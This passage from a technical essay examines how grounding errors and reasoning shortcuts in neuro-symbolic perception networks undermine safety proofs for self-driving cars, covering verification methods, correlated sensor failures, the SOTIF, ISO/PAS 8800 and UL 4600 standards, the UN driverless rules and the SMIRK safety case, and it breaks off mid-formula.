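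Abductive Learning can also reduce the severity of shortcuts. It trains the network on whichever combination that explains the label is closest to the network's output. But if the network classifies a lone pedestrian as "red light only", that output already explains "stop", so the procedure keeps it and reinforces the error. Yang and colleagues prove that the shortcut risk is never higher than with ordinary neuro-symbolic training, and that it falls with the error rate of the distance function used to choose the closest combination. A good distance function must therefore already contain some knowledge of what pedestrians look like. If all distances are equal and ties are broken at random, the network learns to give each stop combination a probability of one third, much as it does with smoothing.

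### Combining remedies

Remedies that fail alone can work when combined. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies on the digit task, using only pairs of two even or two odd digits for training. All the networks already processed each digit separately. The table shows the F1 scores for the digits.

| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
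| none | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| concept supervision | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| entropy and concept supervision | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| all three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Annotating every digit in every training pair should have worked on its own, so the supervision in this test was probably partial or had little weight in the objective. The researchers treat a digit score below 95 as a typical sign of a shortcut. By that standard, only three of the combinations in the table succeed, and none of them uses the Semantic Loss. Single remedies also sometimes made the answers worse. For example, adding reconstruction lowered the sum score of Logic Tensor Networks from 98 to 76.

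Combining remedies does not always help, because some of them conflict. Smoothing spreads probability over several reports, while concept supervision and reconstruction both favor a single definite report, so no network can fully satisfy all three. Each added loss term also needs a weight, and developers often choose weights by the action score, which does not measure whether the concepts have improved.

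### The comparison table and newer work

The overview by Marconato and colleagues rates ten remedies on four groups of tasks: digit arithmetic, two kinds of scenes with simple shapes (Kandinsky and Clevr), and BDD-OIA. In the version below, "yes" means the remedy prevents all shortcuts, "no" means it does not prevent all of them, and a dash means the overview lists no evaluation.

| Remedy | Extra annotation | Guaranteed to lower the count | Digits | Kandinsky | Clevr | BDD-OIA |
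|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rule editing | no | no | – | – | – | – |
| Several rules | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Prototypes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Abduction | no | no | yes | – | – | no |
| Entropy | no | no | – | – | – | no |
| Smoothing | no | no | – | – | – | – |
| Reconstruction | no | yes | yes | – | – | – |
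| Contrastive learning | no | no | – | – | – | – |
| Separate processing of objects | no | yes | – | no | – | – |

None of the four remedies tested on BDD-OIA removes all shortcuts, and the table lists no BDD-OIA test for the other six. Some of the digit entries overstate how well a remedy works. Reconstruction gets a "yes", although it left the digit scores at about zero in the 2023 experiment above, and concept supervision alone did little better. A "yes" seems to mean that the remedy has worked on at least one digit task. The table also shows no digit result for separate processing, even though it removed every shortcut in the same experiments when the data were complete.

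A "no" on BDD-OIA also needs careful interpretation, since the remedy may still be useful. Concept supervision clearly improved the concepts there, but a dataset with such faulty annotations could hardly show that a remedy had worked completely.

Newer results do not overturn these entries. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototype models improved the concepts on BDD-OIA, but the overview, which includes their work, still lists prototypes as not removing all shortcuts. The concept scores in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* were too low to overturn the entries. Researchers continue to work on prototypes, for example in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026). A convincing test on road scenes would need exact annotations and a second rule, which the rendered scenes of SDD-OIA already provide.

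## What a proof about the stop rule establishes

Engineers can prove mathematically that software applies a stop rule correctly to every possible input, which road testing cannot do. But the rule's inputs are reports from the perception system, so the proof covers actual pedestrians only with further assumptions about how those reports match the road. None of the remedies tested on real road images removes every grounding error, so a report can still be wrong even when the software is proven to apply the rule correctly.

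### The argument in four premises

The argument from a verified rule to a safe car has four premises.

| Premise | What can support it | Effect of a grounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rule demands a stop wherever one is needed | A proof, relative to a formal description of traffic | None |
| 2. The software applies the rule to the reported concepts | A proof from the program code | None |
| 3. The reported concepts are true whenever the decision depends on them | Comparison with annotated scenes | Makes the premise false |
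| 4. The evidence for premise 3 holds in the conditions of use | Comparison of the tested scenes with the roads in question | Makes the premise false if the error appears only outside the tested scenes |

If the first three premises are true on the roads where the car drives, its software commands a stop wherever one is needed. Premise 4 is the reason to believe premise 3 on roads where nobody has compared the reports with the scene.

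Formal methods deal best with premise 2. The simple stop rule has four combinations of reports to check, and a computer can easily check even the two million combinations of 21 concepts. DeepProbLog satisfies this premise by design.

Under Premise 1, a proof about the stop rule can only be relative to a description of traffic. An engineer can prove that the rule derives "stop" whenever the description contains a pedestrian or a red light. The proof does not cover a reason to stop that the description leaves out, such as a police officer's raised hand.

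Premise 3 has no comparable proof, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The premise requires the reports from which the rule derives its decision to be true. One true report of a hazard is enough for "stop", but "go" requires both "no pedestrian" and "no red light" to be true. The car in the opening example violates this premise when it encounters a lone pedestrian, because it derives "stop" from a report of a red light that isn't there. The argument's conclusion is still true in that scene, but the argument no longer supports it.

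A developer could replace premise 3 with the weaker premise that the reports lead to the same decision as the true concepts would. The opening car satisfies this premise, and tests of its actions can support it. But the same tests would work for an end-to-end model without any rule, so the proof about the rule would add very little.

Changing the rule also means answering the question again, because the decision may then depend on different reports. If a network omits the pedestrian whenever there is a red light, the ordinary rule still derives "stop" from the true report of a red light, but the ambulance's emergency rule derives "go" from the false report that no pedestrian is present.

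Of the road incidents described earlier, Uber's one-second braking delay violated premise 1, while Cruise's false side impact and the false answer about the school bus signals in Austin violated premise 3.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a much more detailed rule than "stop for a pedestrian or a red light". In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to formalise the duty of care in driving. They aim only for a car that never causes an accident, since no car can prevent others from crashing into it.

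For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max.

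Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres during the response time and then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car needs 20² / 16 = 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

When the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b_min or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous situations that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. Assuming the front car could brake without limit would remove the last term and raise the distance to 65.4 metres, but they warn that such caution would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They propose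 that regulators help settle the values.

This strongly supports premise 1, but the formula needs the true gap and the true speeds. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the driving policy, they explicitly assume a "utopic sensing state" that represents the world faithfully, and they turn to sensing errors afterwards. If perception assigns a speed of 20 m/s to a stationary car ahead, the software calculates a safe distance of 40.4 metres instead of the correct 65.4. Suppose the approaching car starts to respond at 40.4 metres, accelerates during the response time as the formula allows, and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s². It hits the stationary car at about 14 m/s (51 km/h), which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem assumes correct speeds.

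RSS's rules also depend on how the car classifies people and traffic lights. A person standing in the road could set off in any direction, so with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the car must be able to stay outside a circle of 50 centimetres around her. If a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light and the car has a green one, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement. A car that misreads its own red light as green would make that assumption when she has the right to cross. If the software records a person only as a red light, with no object at her position, it cannot apply the 50-centimetre circle to her.

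The paper's list of sensing errors includes missed objects, ghost objects, inaccurate measurements and this kind of mistake, in which the system detects an object but misinterprets it, for example by getting the colour of a traffic light wrong. For comfort, the paper allows such errors with a small probability, measured on recordings of human drivers, while for safety it relies on redundant sensing.

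### Checking a network against another network

RSS leaves perception outside the proof, whereas neuro-symbolic verification tries to bring it in. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the requirement that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. Existing tools could not check this, because it would have to be written as constraints on pixels. Their solution is to let a second neural network, the specification network, stand in for the definition of a stop sign. The check has four steps:

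1. Train a specification network to detect stop signs.
2. State the property: if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network must output "decelerate".
3. Translate both networks and the negation of the property into one logical formula, with a constraint for each neuron.
4. Let a solver search for an image that satisfies the formula.

If no such image exists, the property holds for every possible image, including those nobody has photographed. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample.

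Xie and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for traffic signs and handwritten digits, not on a driving network. For ten kinds of German traffic sign, they checked whether the classifier output a sign's label whenever a specification network detected that sign, and all the classifiers passed. For digits, the solver found a counterexample in every case except one, which ran out of time. The sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels, and the classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each. The researchers suspect the low resolution explains the passes, and they stress that they were not testing how well the method scales.

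According to a footnote in the paper, the specification network, rather than the actual label, determines an image's class. For the property "always stops for pedestrians", this means there are four cases to distinguish.

| Pedestrian in the image | Specification network | Car | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | detects one | stops | passes |
| yes | detects one | drives on | fails, correctly |
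| yes | detects none | drives on | passes, although the car is dangerous |
| no | detects one | drives on | fails, although the car is right |

A specification network that never detected a pedestrian would make the property true for every car.

The check is weakest when the car's own concept extractor serves as the specification network. The property then becomes "the car stops whenever it reports a pedestrian", which is part of premise 2. A car that reports every pedestrian as a red light passes under both the ordinary rule and the ambulance's emergency rule, because it never reports a pedestrian and so the property is never tested.

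A separately trained specification network gives much better evidence. If it recognises pedestrians correctly, the solver can find an image in which it detects a pedestrian and the car drives on, which shows that this car breaks the emergency rule. Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators or inspection bodies might supply such networks. The proof then depends on the assumption that the two networks do not miss the same people.

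They also show how to limit a property to familiar images by building in a monitor that reproduces each input image. The property then applies only where the reproduction is close enough, which avoids meaningless counterexamples that look like noise. But if the monitor reproduces snowy images badly, a car can have a valid proof and still have no guarantee on a snowy night.

### Putting the perception error into the proof

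Engineers can state how often the detector's reports are false and calculate the effect on the car, rather than assume the reports are true. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for an automatic emergency brake. The braking rule uses distance and speed to choose no braking, light braking or full braking, but only when the detector reports an obstacle. Otherwise, the car doesn't brake.

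They first divide the distance to the obstacle into segments and count how often the detector finds the obstacle in each. Because a count from a limited sample can be off by chance, they replace it with a confidence interval. Detection may also be easier at the near end of a segment than at the far end, so they estimate the difference with a fitted curve and widen the confidence interval to allow for it. Finally, a program called a model checker combines these confidence intervals with the car's motion and the braking rule to calculate the lowest and highest probability that the car avoids a collision.

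The researchers tried this in the driving simulator CARLA, with a version of the detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected about 181,000 images from 500 approaches at a constant speed to build the perception model. Then they ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 m/s. It failed in 330 runs, which puts the true collision probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. (The safety property counts coming within 5 metres of the obstacle as a collision.)

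The calculated range contained this result for every confidence interval width the researchers tried. The range from an earlier method, which did not use confidence intervals, never contained it. Without the widening step, the new method's range contained the result only when the confidence intervals were narrow. The braking system was plainly unsafe, and the new method correctly showed this, whereas a proof that assumed perfect detection could have certified the same braking rule as safe.

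The guarantee still assumes that the widening is at least as large as the real change in detection probability within each interval. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this assumption largely held in their case studies and leave the theory for later work.

The model also assumes that the chance of detection at each moment depends only on the car's state, so a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. It therefore understates the danger from grounding errors when a detector always misses the same vehicles, such as trailers with an unusual shape, even if the model's average detection rate is right. The experiment could not reveal this problem because every run used the same Prius.

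Separate models for separate conditions would help. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a perception model for each environmental condition and combines it with models of the controller and the vehicle. If a detector fails mainly at night, the night model then shows its poor performance, which an overall average would hide. However, somebody has to think of the condition first, and nobody would create a category for oddly shaped trailers before suspecting a problem with them.

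The calculation can also include premise 4 explicitly. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution. It derives a safety guarantee from sampled runs of the system, then validates that guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate. A guarantee derived in one city would thus be validated against data from another before being used there.

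This approach can handle the error in the opening example, provided that the perception model records what the network reports for each true scene. Suppose the network reports a lone pedestrian as a red light 95% of the time, correctly 4% of the time, and as an empty road 1% of the time. The car then wrongly drives on in 1% of lone-pedestrian scenes under the ordinary stop rule, but in 96% under the emergency rule. An engineer can calculate the second figure before any ambulance uses the software, but could not do so from a model that recorded only the 1% of wrong actions under the ordinary rule.

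### Whether redundant sensing covers the gap

Developers can reply that no single network has to be right, because a car has several sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues for sensing channels that can each operate the car alone. If the software merges camera, radar and lidar data into one picture, the sensors have overlapping fields of view but are not independent. If the channels are separate, a car with mud on its camera lens could continue on radar and lidar.

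The benefit is very large if the channels fail independently. Suppose each of two channels misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the car stops if either channel detects the pedestrian. The car then misses 1 pedestrian in 100 million. But suppose a tenth of each channel's misses come from a shared systematic error, so both miss the same 1 pedestrian in 100,000. The car then misses at least 1 pedestrian in 100,000, a thousand times the rate for independent channels. Making the other nine tenths of the misses rarer would hardly change that rate.

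Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence. They propose three subsystems and treat a situation as safe if at least two of them judge it safe. They assume that for any two subsystems, the probability of failing together is at most c times the product of their separate probabilities. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p and raises a false alarm with probability p, the combined system makes one of these mistakes with probability at most

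6·c·p².

Their target is one such mistake in 10⁹ hours of driving. They calculate that validating each subsystem separately requires about 10⁵ hours of data, while testing the whole system requires about 10⁹ hours.

The saving depends on c. In the example with the shared error, c is about 1,000, so the permitted p falls by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000, and the data needed for each subsystem rise by the same factor. Testing the subsystems separately gives no information about c. The paper gives physical reasons to expect c to be small. Radar works in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. These reasons are plausible, but the paper includes no measurement of joint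 failures.

Other researchers describe cases in which different sensors fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to separate from the background, so both may miss the same one. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps measuring. That assumption can fail when software delays or freezes the data before the channels are combined, or when a calibration fault shifts the positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy.

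### How often separately trained networks fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured shared errors directly, though on small academic image sets. They used the correlation between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks always fail on the same images. For two networks with the same small error rate p and correlation r, the joint error rate is approximately

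r·p + p².

In the example with two channels, the shared error corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1. The measured correlations were higher.

| Task | Difference between the networks | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | same training images | 0.71 |
| Handwritten letters | separate training images | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| Small photographs | same training images | 0.73 to 0.74 |
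| Small photographs | separate training images | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Three-dimensional digits | each network sees a different angle | about 0.25 |

Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Using separate training images helped somewhat, which supports the advice of Xie and colleagues to train a specification network on other data but suggests that this won't be enough. A strong penalty on shared errors during training brought the correlation for letters below 0.3 but reduced accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

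The networks' errors were most correlated on the images where they were most confident. In the most confident eighth of the images, the correlations were between 0.99 and 1. Some of these images may have been mislabeled, which would count as an error for both networks. Even so, the result is a reason not to trust two networks just because both are confident.

These networks got between 9% and 34% of the images wrong, far more than a production detector would, and correlations measured at such high error rates may not hold when errors are rare. Different views of a digit are also a poor substitute for a camera and a lidar, as Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures show that a claim of independent errors needs evidence, but do not give a joint failure rate for cars.

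Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For a joint miss rate of 1 in 100 million, that is roughly 300 million pedestrian encounters, recorded by both channels and checked against the truth. Higher rates take less data to rule out. If the joint miss rate were 1 in 100,000, a set of 300,000 independent encounters would contain three joint misses on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 5%.

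Grounding errors add a common cause of failure that using different sensors does not remove. If annotators leave people in wheelchairs out of "pedestrian" in both training sets, a camera network and a lidar network can both learn to do the same. Two extractors trained through the same stop rule can also learn the same shortcuts.

Redundancy is still a good defence against some grounding errors, since a lidar can detect an object in the road without identifying it. A car that reports a pedestrian as a red light could then stop for the object, even in an emergency when it is allowed to ignore the light. Redundancy helps less with the colour of a light, because lidar and radar measure shape, distance and motion, and a map can show where a traffic light hangs but not whether it is red. Unless the light also transmits its state by radio, the "red light" report depends on cameras alone, and a second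 camera network may well make the same mistakes as the first.

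## What a safety case must show about concepts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car with a stop rule, it has to support the premise that the reported concepts are true whenever the decision depends on them. A proof about the rule does not establish this premise. A developer could offer evidence about each concept, such as the share of pedestrians that the network reports as pedestrians, or only evidence about overall behaviour, such as the share of pedestrians for whom the car stops. Tests of overall behaviour cannot expose an error that has not yet changed what the car does, so it matters which evidence the standards and the law require.

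### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions such as a broken circuit or a programming fault. A network that classifies a pedestrian as a red light has not malfunctioned in this sense, because it does what its training made it do. Hazards from this kind of error fall under ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448 or SOTIF. The standard covers any system, from driver assistance to a driverless car, that depends on complex sensors and algorithms to perceive its surroundings.

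SOTIF addresses functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of technical performance. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The circumstances that cause the mistake are the triggering condition, and the inaccurate perception is the functional insufficiency. A wrong output from a single component, such as a perception network, is an output insufficiency. A grounding error that makes a car brake needlessly or drive on past a person therefore falls within the standard.

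It is less clear how the standard applies to a grounding error that has done no harm so far. By definition, a functional insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to guard against misuse. The car in the opening example stops for every pedestrian, so under the ordinary stop rule its false "red light" report contributes to neither. ISO uses the term "potential functional insufficiency" for a weakness whose contribution to a hazard has not yet been established. A developer could record the confusion under that term and review it whenever the rule changes, but would have to know about it first, and tests of stopping alone would not reveal it.

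Under the standard, developers identify hazards, set a criterion for acceptable risk, test the system in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring after release. Its table of contents lists separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system, so perception needs its own evidence. The clause on sensing determines whether that evidence must cover each concept, but it is in the paid text, not the free preview. The public definitions focus more on behaviour. ISO's example of a validation target is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour, and a car with the error described in the opening could pass it.

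SOTIF also covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions. The false answer about the school bus signals in Austin would therefore belong in a SOTIF analysis even though a person gave it.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO's supplement for machine learning, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024), addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by errors or output insufficiencies in the vehicle's AI components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a network that estimates battery charge, and describes how developers assign safety requirements to the AI system in addition to the usual ISO 26262 process. That study could leave out SOTIF because a battery has no complex sensors, but a camera system needs all three standards.

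According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the requirements for the AI system from sources that include the functions it must perform, the range of inputs it must handle, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. A requirement on a single concept, such as "report 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres", would fit this scheme.

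A safety case cannot take its tolerable error rates from ISO/PAS 8800. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that the standard assumes someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this has not been done for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A stop rule makes these rates harder to derive, because the tolerable error rate for "red light" depends on how the rule uses the report.

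ISO's published contents list includes clauses on testing the AI component separately, on categories of evidence, and on balancing numerical targets with qualitative arguments. The part on deriving safety requirements has a clause on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. That term covers both a detector trained on annotated pedestrians and a predictor trained on "stop" and "go". If developers test each model against the kind of label it learned from, they check the pedestrian concept in the detector but not in the predictor. The clauses that might address this difference, or call for results per concept, are behind the paywall. ISO has marked both SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, so the requirements may change.

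UL 4600, a standard for fully autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL, sets requirements for the safety case. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* in 2020, when UL released the standard. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard prescribes topics a safety case must address, including the validation of any function that uses machine learning, but sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. According to the scope text on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add points that matter for their own vehicle and operational design domain.

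A developer who follows UL 4600 must therefore argue that perception is good enough, but UL's published description does not specify whether the argument must address each concept separately. Outsiders may never learn how a developer handled this, because developers need not show the contents of the safety case to the public or any third party, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Assessment can include an audit of whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team examine the technical substance. An auditor could find a case complete and traceable even if all its tests scored only whether the car stopped.

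### Legal duties

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are a UN Regulation on vehicle approval and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they set common safety requirements and a shared validation method.

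The duties that bear on perception are general. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a database entry on the technical regulation, lists a safety management system, validation through simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitoring after deployment. Manufacturers must also document a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. That task includes monitoring the surroundings and responding to objects, so a safety case without evidence on perception would be incomplete. But according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, the UN approach avoids a single numerical threshold. None of these summaries mentions evidence for individual concepts.

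The draft also required vehicles to carry equipment that can record safety-relevant data about the driving system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These recordings could help find grounding errors if they included the reported concepts alongside the camera images. If they included only decisions and braking, the car in the opening example would appear to have behaved perfectly.

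Adoption in June did not make these duties binding everywhere. The technical regulation comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties, including the United States, may write it into their own law. Until the US does so, the regulation creates no duty for manufacturers there. In the American cases described earlier, federal regulators used investigations and recalls after something had gone wrong. The UN Regulation comes under a 1958 agreement, to which the EU and the UK are parties, and regulations under that agreement normally take effect at least six months after adoption. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

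### The SMIRK safety case

Because these duties are so general, the developer largely decides what a safety case contains. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the software and 185 gigabytes of images. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. Its operational design domain is deliberately tiny: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

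SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar finds an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the camera image goes to the next step.
2. An object detector, YOLOv5, looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution guard checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images.
4. A set of simple rules tests whether the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
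5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

The top-level claim is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this claim into two requirements. The perception component must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, and it must reject objects that do not resemble the training data. Failing the first requirement means missing a pedestrian, while failing the second can cause "ghost braking" for something that is not a person, which they consider very hard for a driver to counteract.

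They then set numerical limits for the pedestrian concept itself. Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 images that contained human figures and had not been used in training. The table compares the limits with the results for the detector alone and for the detector with the guard.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
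| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Two further requirements concern position error and processing time. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, within the limit of 50. In the simulated drives, the median processing time was 22 milliseconds per image, while a rate of ten images per second would allow 100.

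Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row of the table doesn't fit this conclusion. They originally allowed at most 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss, but they reported the results against a limit of 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% passes only under the second limit. The difference matters because this requirement best separates random misses from systematic ones. A detector that always misses the same 7% of people would satisfy the limit on single images but badly fail the limit on sequences.

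### What the guard costs

The guard is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce familiar images. SMIRK rejects an object if the average squared error of the reproduction exceeds 0.004. In the tests, the guard rejected every cube, cone, sphere and pyramid that the detector had misclassified as a person.

The guard runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot help when the detector misses one. It also does little to check the conditions on the road. An early version examined the whole image and reacted to major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not tell simple shapes from people, so Borg and colleagues switched to examining the area around the detected object. They also turned the guard off for objects closer than ten metres, where it was unreliable.

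The guard creates new misses by rejecting real pedestrians, and the number of misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. (One published table gives 2,972, which does not match its own count of correct detections.) The test images contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker in nearly equal numbers, but 2,546 of the 2,762 correct detections that the guard cancelled were of the construction worker. Another 203 were of the child and 13 were of the woman.

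If a third of the roughly 92,000 close-range images show the construction worker, the guard rejected him in about 8% of them. That is above the 7% limit for pedestrians in general, although the average over all three pedestrian figures is 3.2%. Borg and colleagues examined children in detail as the most troublesome group and found that SMIRK missed 0.81% of them within 50 metres, but they did not single out the construction worker. His work clothes may look unlike the casual and business clothes in the training images.

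SMIRK is also designed to treat an object as an anomaly in all later images once the guard has rejected it. One wrongly rejected image of a construction worker could therefore stop the car from braking for him at all. This did not happen in the simulated drives, in which SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and hit the pedestrian in only two, where the person started 15 or 20 metres away.

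### What SMIRK would reveal about a grounding error

SMIRK's evidence is better suited to finding grounding errors than a count of correct stops. The simulator supplies the exact position of every pedestrian, and the tests compare the detector's reports with those positions image by image. A detector that failed to report pedestrians would fail these tests even if the car braked for some other reason. Separate results for men, women, children, runners and partly hidden people also made it possible to find the problem with the construction worker in the published figures.

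The project ran into a grounding error during development. A simulated scene contains only what a programmer puts there, so at first the only objects on the road were people. Borg and colleagues had to add images of cylinders, annotated as containing no pedestrian, before the detector could distinguish people from simple shapes. Without those images, "pedestrian" apparently meant little more than "something on the road". Adding them did not fully fix the problem, because the finished detector still mistook some cones and pyramids for people and needed the guard to reject them.

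SMIRK's tests would miss other errors. SMIRK has only one concept, and its road has no traffic lights, so it cannot confuse a pedestrian with a red light. All eight human figures in its data walk, run or stand upright against open fields. A detector that relied on the fields, or on there being only one object in view, could pass every test and then fail on a city street. The safety case accounts for this limit by claiming safety only for that small domain. The tests could support a safety case for a city car only if a developer repeated them with city streets, crowds and red lights.

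### How much clean encounters prove

Repeating such tests for each setting takes a great many encounters. Suppose that a system fails in a share p of encounters and that each encounter is independent of the others. The probability of n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

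because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean run of that length would occur less than one time in twenty.

After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a car that has to stop for 100 pedestrians a day would fail about once every ten days. One failure among the 3,000 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. If the developer retrains the network to correct that failure, the old encounters don't count as tests of the new network, so the developer has to start counting again from zero.

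The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 clean encounters took place at night in the rain. The bound is 1 in 1,000 for all conditions together, but about 1 in 10 (3/30) for rainy nights. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain, a red light in view, a child, and a wheelchair, give 32 combinations. Supporting a rate of 1 in 1,000 for each combination would take 96,000 clean encounters. A developer who assumes that the conditions act separately, for example that rain reduces detection as much by night as by day, needs fewer encounters. This assumption is risky for grounding errors, because a network may report people correctly except when a red light is also in view.

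Large image counts do not solve the problem. SMIRK's 208,884 test images come from 1,848 simulated scenes with pedestrians and a few with shapes, and neighbouring images in a scene are almost identical. The test had just three people to show how appearance affects detection. Four of the 25 simulated drives involved the construction worker. SMIRK braked in all four, but even if these had been random encounters, the upper bound on its failure rate with him would be 53%.

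What the testers count as a failure matters just as much. If the opening car meets 3,000 lone pedestrians and stops every time, a tester who scores decisions records no failures, while one who scores the pedestrian report records 3,000. Scoring concepts needs no extra driving, only a log of the reports and someone to compare them with the images. It also gives a stronger result, because if all the concepts were right in 3,000 encounters, the bound of 1 in 1,000 holds for perception errors under any rule that uses those concepts, as long as the scenes stay the same.

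### Evidence after a changed rule

A developer who has tested only decisions cannot always reuse the results after changing the rule. Write β for the old rule, β′ for the new one, and α for the network's concept map. Tests of the old decisions can show that

β(α(g)) = β(g)

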